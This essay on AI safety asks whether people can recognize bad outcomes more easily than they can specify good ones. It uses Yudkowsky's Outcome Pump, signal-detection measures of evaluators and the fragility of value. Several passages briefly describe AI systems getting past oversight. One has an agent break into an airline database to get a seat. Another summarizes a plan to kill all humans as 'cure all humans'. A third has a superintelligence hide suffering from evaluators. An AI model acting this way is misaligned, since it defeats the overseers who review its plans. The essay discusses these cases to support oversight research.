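# Recognizing gross catastrophes and noticing subtle losses of value

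## The claim that bad outcomes are easier to recognize than good ones are to specify

The recognition asymmetry is the claim that it is easier to recognize a bad outcome when shown it than to specify good outcomes in advance. The claim matters in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. If it holds, researchers can build a powerful system without first writing down human values in full, which is very hard. The system can make proposals, and people can review them and reject the bad ones.

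### The Outcome Pump

A much-cited story about a burning building shows both halves of the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tells it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which grants wishes without having a mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the Pump is connected to a coin and set to reset time until the coin lands heads, anyone who flips the coin will see heads.

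The user can also give different outcomes different reset probabilities, using a scoring rule that Yudkowsky calls the future function. An outcome with ordinary probability p and reset probability r has a weight of p(1 − r). For a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% on heads and 1% on tails, the weights are 0.005 and 0.495, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The Pump makes high-scoring futures more likely, by any physically possible route, and contains no information about what the user wants beyond the score.

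In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The Pump cannot interpret English, so the user holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the Pump match it and select her whole body, and sets the score to rise with her distance from the center of the building. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws the mother's shattered body rapidly away from the center, which earns an excellent score.

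The user knows at once that the explosion is a horrible outcome, and needs no theory of value to see it. But the user had not thought of forbidding explosions, and forbidding them now doesn't help much. Suppose the user adds a penalty for any outcome that spreads the building materials over too large a volume. Then the mother falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then parodies a carefully drafted wish, with clauses against exploding the building, against crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and against waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to take out the body. Each clause forbids an outcome that the user would instantly recognize as bad, but there is no obvious point at which the list would be complete.

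The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any outcome in which the user presses it. The button seems to cover everything the user forgot to mention, since any outcome that upsets the user enough to press it becomes extremely unlikely. In the story, a flaming beam falls from the sky and kills the user too, just as they start to reach for the button.

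The penalty applies only if the user presses the button, whatever the user feels. An outcome therefore avoids the penalty if the user is satisfied, but also if the user is dead. It would also avoid the penalty if the user went home content and never found out that anything was wrong, a possibility that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. In a 2012 retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, the button rolls back time, and the user presses it after the explosion and tries a better wish. Even this version helps only a user who notices in time that something is wrong.

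### What the asymmetry asserts

The story involves three abilities, and it is easy to run them together.

Specifying good outcomes means writing, before seeing any results, a rule that distinguishes them from bad ones. The rule has to work for every outcome the device might reach, including those nobody has imagined.

Foreseeing bad outcomes means listing beforehand the ways a particular rule could go wrong. People can do some of this, but Yudkowsky points out that they consistently fail to consider the plans they would rate lowest, so a wish sounds much safer than it is. He gives a real example from biology, where some early biologists expected that selection for small groups would make animals restrain their own breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is obvious in hindsight, but according to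 Yudkowsky, the biologists missed it because they only saw the solutions they would have used themselves.

Recognizing a bad outcome means judging a single case that has already been presented. The user of the Pump can do this without difficulty.

A precise statement of the asymmetry must specify the evaluator, the description and the class of outcomes. The evaluator is the person, group or AI system that approves or rejects an outcome or plan. The description is the finite account of the outcome that the evaluator sees. The asymmetry holds for a given class of outcomes if the evaluator, judging from descriptions, sorts good outcomes from bad ones more reliably than any rule the same evaluator could have written in advance. Reliability must account for both misses, where the evaluator approves a bad outcome, and false alarms, where it rejects a good one, because an evaluator that rejects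 everything has no misses but is useless.

The claim compares how hard it is to recognize bad outcomes with how hard it is to specify good ones, so it can be true even for an evaluator who is still quite bad at recognizing bad outcomes. It can also hold for some bad outcomes, such as burning buildings, but not for others.

The claim resembles a familiar fact about puzzles, that checking a completed sudoku is much quicker than completing one. But the sudoku checker mechanically applies rules that fit in a sentence or two. Someone who looks over a proposed future has no such rules, and if they did, they could have used them as the specification.

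A short forum post, *Is checking that a state of the world is not dystopian easier...*, poses the problem roughly as follows. Let D(S) be true when a state of the world S is dystopian. Start from a random state, and if D(S) is true, change S a little in a non-dystopian direction. The post asks, but doesn't answer, whether writing down D, evaluating D for a given state, and finding the right direction of change are each easier than constructing a good state outright. These are different problems. Evaluating D shows whether a state is dystopian, but not how to improve it. An evaluator can filter proposals, but someone or something else has to come up with a good one.

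Researchers who try to write objectives for AI systems report an experience much like that of the Pump's user. In a MIRI research agenda, Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) observed that naive attempts to write a formal objective usually produce functions that, on inspection, turn out to reward unintended behavior. This is decent evidence for the asymmetry, though the inspectors were specialists who were looking for problems.

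The same pattern appears with present-day AI agents, programs that act on a request using tools such as a web browser. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, note that a person who asks a friend for coffee never has to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, and that nobody could list all such exceptions. They propose scoring agents by having people judge whether the result matches what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This in effect relies on people being able to recognize a bad result more easily than they can specify a good one.

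One of their examples, though, shows how much recognizing a bad outcome depends on how it is described. An agent that cannot find a seat on a sold-out flight breaks into the airline's booking database and forces a reservation. A user who sees only the confirmed booking has no reason to object, but would object strongly if told how the agent got the seat.

### Warnings before instructions

Three years before the wishes essay, Yudkowsky had already treated warnings differently from positive instructions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. These improved people might want things that present people find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that a wish should have less weight the harder it is to explain to people now and the less predictable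 it is, but that a positive instruction ("do this") should lose weight much faster than a warning ("Yikes! Don't do that!").

He gives the example of an 80% probability that our distant future selves will hugely value cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

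This rule sets how much weight to give a "no", and it doesn't show that a "no" is more accurate than a "yes". Yudkowsky argues for it on the grounds that ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes less influence than steering into one. That holds when the futures to avoid are the narrow slice, but if the good futures are, one can rule out bad ones for a very long time without reaching a good one. Later in the same paper he demoted the rule to an auxiliary one because he feared that requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

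He kept the idea that people's objections should be able to change the system. "If we scream, the rules change," he wrote, and the system should also anticipate later screams. (A related idea, the Last Judge, gives one person a final veto.) He then imagined an AI built on ten moral principles when human psychology has hundreds of drives. Such an AI might protect people from harm but sacrifice their liberty, and he assumed that humanity would object. That seems reasonable for liberty, but it is much less clear that people would object to losing components of value they seldom think about.

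### Users who check plans

Other proposals have ordinary users do the checking. A task-directed AI carries out limited tasks that its users set. The entry *Task-directed AGI* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts it with a "Sovereign", which acts autonomously on long-term goals. A task-directed AI can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided that it correctly identifies which situations are ambiguous. In a version that Yudkowsky sketches in the discussion below the entry, people give the AI a short-term objective, it describes its plan and the probable consequences, they check these, it acts, and they look at the results before asking for anything more. A companion entry, *Safe plan identification and verification*, includes as part of the problem that the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is actually okay. The hope is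 that an acceptable cure for cancer is easier to describe than everything of value. It is a further question whether limited tasks leave the user with only gross catastrophes to catch.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that involving a human in every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. A user who can recognize mass murder may also approve a plan for it if the system's summary is misleading. *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives the example of a plan to kill all humans that the system summarizes as "cure all humans".

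### What an AI understands and what it values

Many readers took the story of the Pump as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand what people want. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay rejecting this reading. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on how much a superintelligence's goals would have to contain. It is not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand, and its central example isn't an AI.

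In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky gave 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure for the complexity, though any number between a hundred and a billion would make the same point. He added that, as far as the essay shows, supplying those bits might be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions.

That could turn recognition into specification, but a yes-or-no answer carries one bit only when both answers are equally likely. If people reject 99 of every 100 proposals, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, so collecting the same total number of bits takes at least 165,000 answers. The questions must also cover every component that matters, and people must answer them correctly.

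AI systems might be able to evaluate outcomes in place of humans. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person could. He thought people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its verdicts as an adequate "human value function". He accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that getting an AI to care about those verdicts would remain a separate problem. However, his standard of adequacy is an ordinary person's judgment, so a model that meets it may overlook whatever ordinary people overlook.

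How much this matters depends on how much worse an oversight would make the future. The fragility of value is the thesis that losing a single component of human values can destroy most of a future's worth. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) defends the thesis for more than one component, but not for all of them. Values could be complex without being fragile, in which case a future missing a few components would still be nearly as good as a complete one.

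In the wishes essay, Yudkowsky lists trade-offs that a wish leaves open, including whether the mother's life would be worth the destruction of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor, along with all memories of it. Someone who read about this beforehand could object, but afterwards nobody would press the Regret Button, because nobody would know the fugue had existed. The examples that make the recognition asymmetry convincing are explosions and deaths, which leaves open whether it also holds for losses that are harder to notice.

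## What makes a loss of value gross or subtle

The words "gross" and "subtle" each describe both the size of a loss, meaning how much value the world loses, and its visibility, meaning how easily an evaluator notices the loss from the description. The explosion in the story of the Outcome Pump is both large and visible, but a loss can be one without being the other.

| | Easy to see | Hard to see |
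|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | A thief steals a car | A manufacturer makes each box of cereal 2% lighter |
| **Large loss** | A nuclear war kills almost everyone | A rich, busy civilization contains no conscious beings |

The example of the stolen car comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Both measure the size of a risk, and neither records how hard the risk is to notice. Bostrom's example of a global risk that humanity could survive is the thinning of the ozone layer, which nobody could have seen without instruments.

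Three of the four cells pose little problem for the recognition asymmetry. Almost anyone would reject a nuclear war, and missing a small loss does little harm. The dispute is about large losses that are hard to see. Someone who trusts human review can argue that these are rare, because anything that matters enormously to people would show up somewhere they look, or that they are common but a careful evaluator would notice them anyway. A critic has to argue that they are common and that even a careful evaluator might miss them.

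A gross catastrophe is an outcome that is bad in ways almost any evaluator checks for, such as mass death or agony. A subtle loss of value may be enormous, but an evaluator making those checks would see nothing wrong.

### Four sources of subtlety

Losses can be hard to see for at least four reasons, and an evaluator needs different help with each.

A loss of value can be subtle because something is missing, which leaves the evaluator with nothing wrong to find. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes Bostrom's description of "an uninhabited society", which is advanced and full of complex structures, some of them smarter than anything alive today, but contains no being whose welfare matters morally. An evaluator could inspect this society for years without finding a victim, and would notice the loss only by thinking to check whether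 anyone was there.

A loss of value may be concealed. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, considers whether a world could be terrible by human standards in a way that nobody could explain to humans. In the comments, he points out that checking for suffering would be hard, or even impossible, if a superintelligence had deliberately obscured it. Billions of people might be in agony, but the description of the world would leave them out, and asking more questions would help only if the answers were true.

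A loss of value may be subtle because it is gradual. Bostrom calls a future a "whimper" if an advanced civilization evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have almost disappeared. In one of his cases, civilizations race to colonize space, and selection favors colonizers that spend everything they have on sending out more colonizers. An evaluator who compared each century only with the one before might approve every step, but would probably object if they compared the last century with the first.

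Finally, the evaluator may not know of the value at stake, or may not accept it. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, lists features of today's world that various moral views regard as catastrophic. One example, under pro-life ethics, is the more than 70 million abortions each year. An evaluator who rejects pro-life ethics can read the same figure and see no catastrophe. A fuller description won't settle the disagreement, because the two sides agree about the facts. It is also unclear how to score the evaluator, who has missed a catastrophe if pro-life ethics is right and has correctly approved if it is wrong.

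These sources can combine. According to the EA Forum entry, the uninhabited society could come about through mass outsourcing to AI agents or digital copies of people, which might well happen gradually, and those agents and copies might insist that they were conscious.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can also be used to measure an evaluator's performance. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language models that check recommendations, treats rejection as the positive response, and the same convention works here. A hit is a bad outcome that the evaluator rejects, a miss is a bad outcome that it approves, and a false alarm is a good outcome that it rejects. Approving a good outcome is confusingly known by the standard term "correct rejection", because the evaluator correctly rejects the idea that something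 is wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outcomes that the evaluator rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of good outcomes that it rejects.

In the simplest version of the theory, each outcome gives the evaluator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad outcomes give more on average, but the amounts vary, so good and bad outcomes form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The evaluator rejects an outcome when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

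d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An evaluator that rejects good and bad outcomes equally often has a sensitivity of 0, and tossing a coin would work as well. A second formula gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the evaluator is slow to object, and a negative c means that it is quick to.

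Sensitivity and threshold need to be measured separately because people can miss something either by not detecting it or by being reluctant to report it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) gave people a visual task, showed some of them an unexpected extra item, and asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an extra item said yes, as did about 7.3% of those who were not. That gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a threshold of 0.45, so people were reluctant to report what they saw. In another experiment, the extra item was a red line, and 28.6% of people denied noticing anything. Yet 63.6% of these people correctly answered which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer who feels vaguely uneasy about a plan but says nothing may be in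 a similar position. Encouragement to speak up would help that reviewer, but not one who has no evidence that anything is wrong.

How readily an evaluator should object depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. It is a likelihood ratio, β: the evaluator should reject an outcome if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad outcome as from a good one. In terms of outcomes, the best value is

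β = [P(good) ÷ P(bad)] × [(value of approving a good outcome + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Suppose that one proposal in 100 is bad, that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that correct decisions add no further value. Then β is 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1, and an evaluator with a sensitivity of 2 should reject 98% of bad proposals and 56% of good ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains its error rates with a similar example, a 99% hit rate and a 58% false alarm rate. Such an overseer would look nearly perfect if judged by its hit rate alone. Whether it is too suspicious depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

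In practice, thresholds can also shift because the thing being looked for is rare. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, found that the rarity of mismatched photographs changed the checkers' threshold but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity. Someone who reviews hundreds of harmless plans may likewise become more willing to approve the next one.

### One evaluator, two sensitivities

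Sensitivity depends on both the evaluator and the kind of loss. An evaluator might reject 5% of good outcomes, 99% of gross catastrophes and 8% of subtle losses. Its overall score would then depend on which bad outcomes the tester included.

| Bad outcomes in the test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross catastrophes only | 99% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Subtle losses only | 8% | 5% | 0.2 |
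| 900 gross, 100 subtle | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| 100 gross, 900 subtle | 17% | 5% | 0.7 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A tester who used mostly explosions and massacres would report that it recognizes 90% of bad outcomes. That figure is accurate for that test, but it is almost no evidence of how the evaluator judges subtle losses, and it approved 92 of the 100 subtle losses.

The evaluator needs better evidence or a better idea of what to look for, because making it more suspicious would also make it reject too many good outcomes. At its current sensitivity to subtle losses, catching half of them would mean rejecting about 40% of good outcomes, and catching 90% would mean rejecting about 85%.

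Tests therefore need to report results by type of loss. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) did something similar with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. It looked separately at major and minor errors and at the types that reviewers missed. Tests should also ask evaluators for their reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that a bad recommendation violates. If an evaluator rejects the uninhabited society because its buildings are ugly, the designers can fix the buildings and submit it again.

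### Suffering worlds and contented worlds

Kaj Sotala's comment on Armstrong's post suggests one way to sort bad worlds by how hard they are to detect. Some worlds conflict with their inhabitants' own values and make them suffer. Sotala wrote that these seem fairly straightforward to detect, given a reasonable definition of suffering, because one can check whether they contain immense amounts of it. In other worlds the inhabitants don't suffer, but we might consider their lives hellish by our own values. Sotala's example was a society like that of *Brave New World*, where people are happy at the cost of their individuality. An evaluator needs to understand what we value besides the absence of suffering to reject such a world.

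Armstrong replied that a superintelligence could hide the suffering. Sotala agreed, and claimed only that looking for suffering seems easier than working out human values and then checking whether a world satisfies them. That seems right, but if suffering can be hidden, suffering worlds are not always gross catastrophes in the sense of being easy to see. Another commenter, avturchin, imagined a pain far worse than any felt on Earth, which strikes only animals and people who cannot speak, such as young children and patients close to death. Everyone else lives a normal, happy life, and the world looks much like ours.

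Asking the inhabitants of a contented world also doesn't help to reveal a loss of value. The philosopher Toby Ord divides dystopias into those that none, some or most of the people living in them want. In Scott Alexander's example, retold in the EA Forum entry, everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone else would unite to kill anyone who stopped. Every citizen hates the system, so an honest survey would expose it at once, whereas people in a contented world would rate theirs highly. Forethought adds that future people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

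Sotala suggested that evaluators might identify some worlds that have lost value, even though their people are content, by looking at the transition to them. If many people had to be forced to adapt, the transition would involve a lot of suffering, which evaluators could detect without a thorough theory of value. This works for a sudden change that people resist, but much less well if each generation is happy with slightly less than the one before.

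### Whether "catastrophe" is the right word

Sotala also doubted that a contented world deserves to be called a hellworld. The word suggests negative value, but a society of superficially happy people sounded to Sotala more like "overall low positive value". Living there would not be a fate worse than death for someone who had grown up with its norms.

The disagreement is partly about which baseline to measure from. Forethought sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and uses gambles between the two to define intermediate values. If a contented world is worth 0.05, it is better than extinction, which fits Sotala's description, but it has still lost 95% of the possible value, nearly as much as extinction. A world of mass torture would be below 0.

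Calling the contented world a catastrophe on this scale implies that a gamble many people would refuse is worth taking. If that world is worth only 0.05, then a 6% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than having the contented world for certain. People who would refuse the gamble can reasonably conclude that the contented world is worth more than 0.05. Forethought accepts that its view is not intuitively obvious, since futures that fall far short of the best one might still be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

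Whether a loss is gross or subtle also depends on the moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a world where everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because it would miss most of the happiness it could have had. Under views that give priority to preventing suffering, the uninhabited society might not be a catastrophe at all.

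Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, even a contented world qualifies if it falls far enough short of what was possible and the shortfall is permanent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, similarly counts a world with "civilization intact" as an existential catastrophe if it is locked into a terrible form with "little or no value".

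Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, which he calls bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, include both visible and hidden losses. In a bang, which Bostrom calls the most obvious kind, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into something greater, which might look like ordinary history to the people living through it. In a shriek, an advanced civilization arises but realizes only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's shrieks is a repressive world government, which evaluators would presumably notice. In another, a single person's mind is copied into a computer, becomes vastly intelligent and shapes the world to its own preferences. How bad that looks depends on the preferences.

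In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the classes of existential risk and introduced flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. His example is a future in which machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. This class fits subtle losses best, because the technology, wealth and order that an evaluator might take as signs of success can all be real. But it also includes obvious flaws, such as a permanent tyranny with superb technology.

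These definitions leave out lasting losses that are not drastic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make civilization 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. That loss is five times the expected loss from the extinction risk, but few people would call a future 95% as good as it might have been a catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, thought it more plausible that most lasting flaws would leave civilization less than 10% as good. On that view, most lasting flaws are catastrophes, however pleasant the resulting world looks. Whether the view is correct depends on how much of a future's value is lost when one component is missing.

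## The argument from one missing ingredient

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. He was answering people who are relaxed about the far future. They picture a galactic civilization of creatures nothing like us, absorbed in their own goals, and see no reason to tie it to the prejudices of present-day humans. Yudkowsky would be delighted with such a civilization, but he thinks it is what the future looks like "if things go right". Without the inherited goals, he expects the future to be dull.

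### Three minds that lack one thing

To show how little has to go wrong, he describes three minds that have nearly all of human values but lack one thing.

One mind lacks the human dislike of repetition. It finds a single, highly optimized experience and replays it everywhere it can reach, until the end of time.

Another mind has the right feelings, but no notion that they should be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky writes that it has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people any experience they want. He thinks the future would have been good if the mind had pursued both the feelings and the real things behind them.

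The last mind makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. But he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

Each mind produces a future that has nearly everything people value but lacks one ingredient. Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that value is fragile.

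In these cases, removing one ingredient also removes others. The unconscious mind also lacks pleasure, love and everything else that someone has to feel. The mind with empty feelings also loses novelty, as Yudkowsky points out, because its impression of ever-new experiences is false. The mind that replays one moment learns nothing after the first run, and any friendship in that moment never develops. These additional losses make the total loss bigger, but they also make it hard to tell how much of it comes from the ingredient that Yudkowsky removed.

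### Which kinds of repetition are boring

Yudkowsky discusses boredom in more detail than any other ingredient. In a companion essay on boredom from the same month, he names three qualities, sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future. He thinks we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three.

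He begins with the idea that an activity is boring if it teaches you nothing new, then makes two exceptions. The first is for things so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, such as breathing or obeying the laws of physics. Breathing teaches you nothing, but you wouldn't want to get bored with it, and more interesting activities depend on simple things like these. The second is for things so general that they leave room for endless variety, such as thinking, or changing your beliefs when you see new evidence.

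Yudkowsky's example of the general kind is a conscious chess program. Each game seems different to it because the opponents and positions are new. If it could watch its own code running, it would see the same routine scoring positions and picking the best move every time. He doesn't think this sameness should make a mind bored with thinking. In his view, people should look for novelty at the level in between, where one discovery or work of art differs from another.

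They also need the right amount of it. Aliens who regarded a video game level as new whenever its pixels changed shade slightly could spend eternity playing what we would consider the same level. Aliens who tired of things much faster than we do would never play a game long enough to get good at it, and their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us. According to Yudkowsky, humans want a "steady trickle" of novelty at the middle level.

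An evaluator who reads that no two days in some future are alike has therefore learned very little. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes that the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern and that static changes constantly, but filling the universe with either would not make it valuable. To find out whether a future has the kind of novelty people care about, the evaluator has to ask what its inhabitants are still learning.

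### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky was writing about what other minds would do with the universe, and not about whether people would recognize the result as bad. Turned into a challenge to the recognition asymmetry, his argument runs like this:

1. The value of a future has several components.
2. Some of these components are necessary, so that without any one of them the rest is worth little.
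3. A description of a future can omit a necessary component without the evaluator noticing.
4. Therefore, an evaluator could approve a future that is nearly worthless.

*Value is Fragile* argues that value has several components and that some are necessary. It says much less about the omission premise, the claim that evaluators can fail to notice when a necessary component is missing. The challenge fails without this premise, because if evaluators always noticed, human review would still work even if human values were as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

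Yudkowsky supports the necessity premise mostly with the three cases. He writes that a full defense would draw on 75% of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and he doesn't attempt one. Much of the remaining argument addresses a different question, whether a value that humans fail to pass on would reappear in other minds by itself. He thinks it would not, because a mind that lacks the value has no reason to want it back.

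Some people would reject the argument because they think that value has only one component. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, describes three accounts of well-being. Hedonists hold that only conscious experiences matter. They have no reason to object to the mind that replays one moment or the mind with empty feelings if the experiences are pleasant enough, but they would object to the unconscious mind. People who hold an objective list view also count goods such as knowledge and friendship, and would object to all three minds. The third account equates well-being with getting what you want, which the first two minds presumably do. Forethought points out that these accounts have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health improve lives according to all of them. Their implications would differ greatly for a civilization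 that could design new kinds of minds.

The conclusion is also only that an evaluator *could* approve a nearly worthless future. For this to happen often, evaluators must overlook the necessary components, and there is some reason to doubt that they would, because people are more likely to check for something the more it matters. But some necessary components have never been absent. Every society anyone has judged had conscious members, so nobody has practised checking for them. Yudkowsky makes the related point that values that seem universal or cosmopolitan are human values too, but have faded "into the invisible background".

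### Adding and multiplying

How much value is lost when one ingredient is missing depends on how the ingredients combine. Suppose each ingredient has a level from 0 to 1, where 1 is the proper level, and novelty is at 0.01 while all the others are at 1.

If the components add, each has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. With a weight of 10% for novelty, the value of the future is

V = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.901

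so the future loses 9.9% of its value. If the components multiply instead, the value is

V = 1 × 1 × … × 0.01 = 0.01

and the future loses 99% of its value.

Yudkowsky claims that at least two different losses would each destroy nearly all value. This can't be true if total value is a weighted sum of the components, whatever their weights, because losing a component completely would then remove only its own weight, and two weights can't both be close to 100%. If one component had a weight of 95%, all the others would share the remaining 5%, and none of them would be necessary. For Yudkowsky to be right, either the components must affect each other's value, or losing one must also cause the loss of others, as losing consciousness does.

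In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is a person appreciating something beautiful. Moore thought that a beautiful object has very little value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness alone has very little value either, but that the two together can be among the best things in life. Yudkowsky's unconscious discoverer is a similar case, with discoveries in place of beauty.

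Moore's principle allows that losing one part can ruin a whole, but it doesn't imply that human value works this way, since the parts might interact only weakly. Moore himself argued that it would be better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either, so he didn't think unseen beauty was worthless.

Many formulas lie between adding and multiplying. The table shows how much value is left under four formulas when novelty falls and everything else stays at its proper level.

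| How novelty combines with the rest | Novelty at 80% | Novelty at 1% | No novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds, with a weight of 10% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Half the value adds, half multiplies | 89% | 46% | 45% |
| Multiplies, but raised to the power 0.1 | 98% | 63% | 0% |
| Multiplies | 80% | 1% | 0% |

If novelty is raised to the power 0.1, a future with no novelty is still worthless, but one with 1% of the proper level keeps most of its value. So having too little of a necessary component isn't always a disaster.

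How far a component is likely to fall depends partly on how hard some agent is pushing for other things. Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different places "when subject to extreme optimization". Agents with similar values tend to do similar things when they pursue those values mildly. Carlsmith thinks some degree of extremity is important to the argument, but how much is an open question. For example, an AI's ideas of being helpful, harmless and honest might be slightly off, and it is unclear how much optimization it would take before it behaved very differently from an AI that had them right. If he is right that extremity matters, futures with no novelty at all should be rarer than futures with somewhat too little, where the formulas differ much less.

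He also gives exceptions. An agent that cares at least a little about satisfying other people's values may leave them a decent future. People whose main concern is preventing suffering have little to fear from a universe full of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer.

Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be a product of fairly independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would lack diversity, and a future of varied, happy engineered drones would lack autonomy, so either could fall far short of the ideal. Forethought gives an example with six factors at levels of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were 0.95, the product would be about 0.67, so one bad factor accounts for most of the loss.

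In the same essay's toy model, each factor is equally likely to have any level between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. The model assumes that nobody is trying to get the factors right and that getting one right doesn't make the others more likely. These assumptions are probably too pessimistic for a civilization that cares about its future.

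Multiplication also gives strange results when there are many factors. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the toy model, 66 factors are enough to bring the expected value down to about that level. The post infers that improving the future could be astronomically more important than making sure humanity survives. But the result could also be evidence that value doesn't have hundreds of components that all multiply.

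In 2004, Yudkowsky himself wrote the components as a sum. His passage about programmers who give an AI ten moral principles describes human values as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. The function has "additive components", U₁ to U₂₄₅ in his illustration, and the programmers transfer only rough versions of the first ten. If the components have equal weights, ignoring one loses 0.4% of the total, while ignoring 235 loses 96%. The programmers have left out nearly everything, so the result can be a disaster even though the components are simply added together.

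The AI in the passage also completely disregards the components it lacks, so it may push some of them below zero. If freedom from pain has a weight of 10% and the AI causes so much agony that its level falls to −20, the total is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, which is worse than nothing. Adding the components therefore limits how much a missing good can lower the total, but not how much an evil can. Agony is also one of the things that evaluators are most likely to look for.

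If the 245 components were multiplied rather than added, a future with every component at 90% of its proper level would be worth about six trillionths of the ideal instead of 90%. Hardly anyone would judge a future that way. Still, the 2004 paper also contains an early version of the fragility claim. It mentions Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but care nothing for their liberty, and concludes, "The future of humankind is lost." In that example, one missing component is enough to lose the future, which is hard to reconcile with adding up 245 components.

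In a more plausible formula, a few components, perhaps including consciousness, would multiply everything else, while most of the others would add to the total. The evaluator would then have a short list of components it must never miss.

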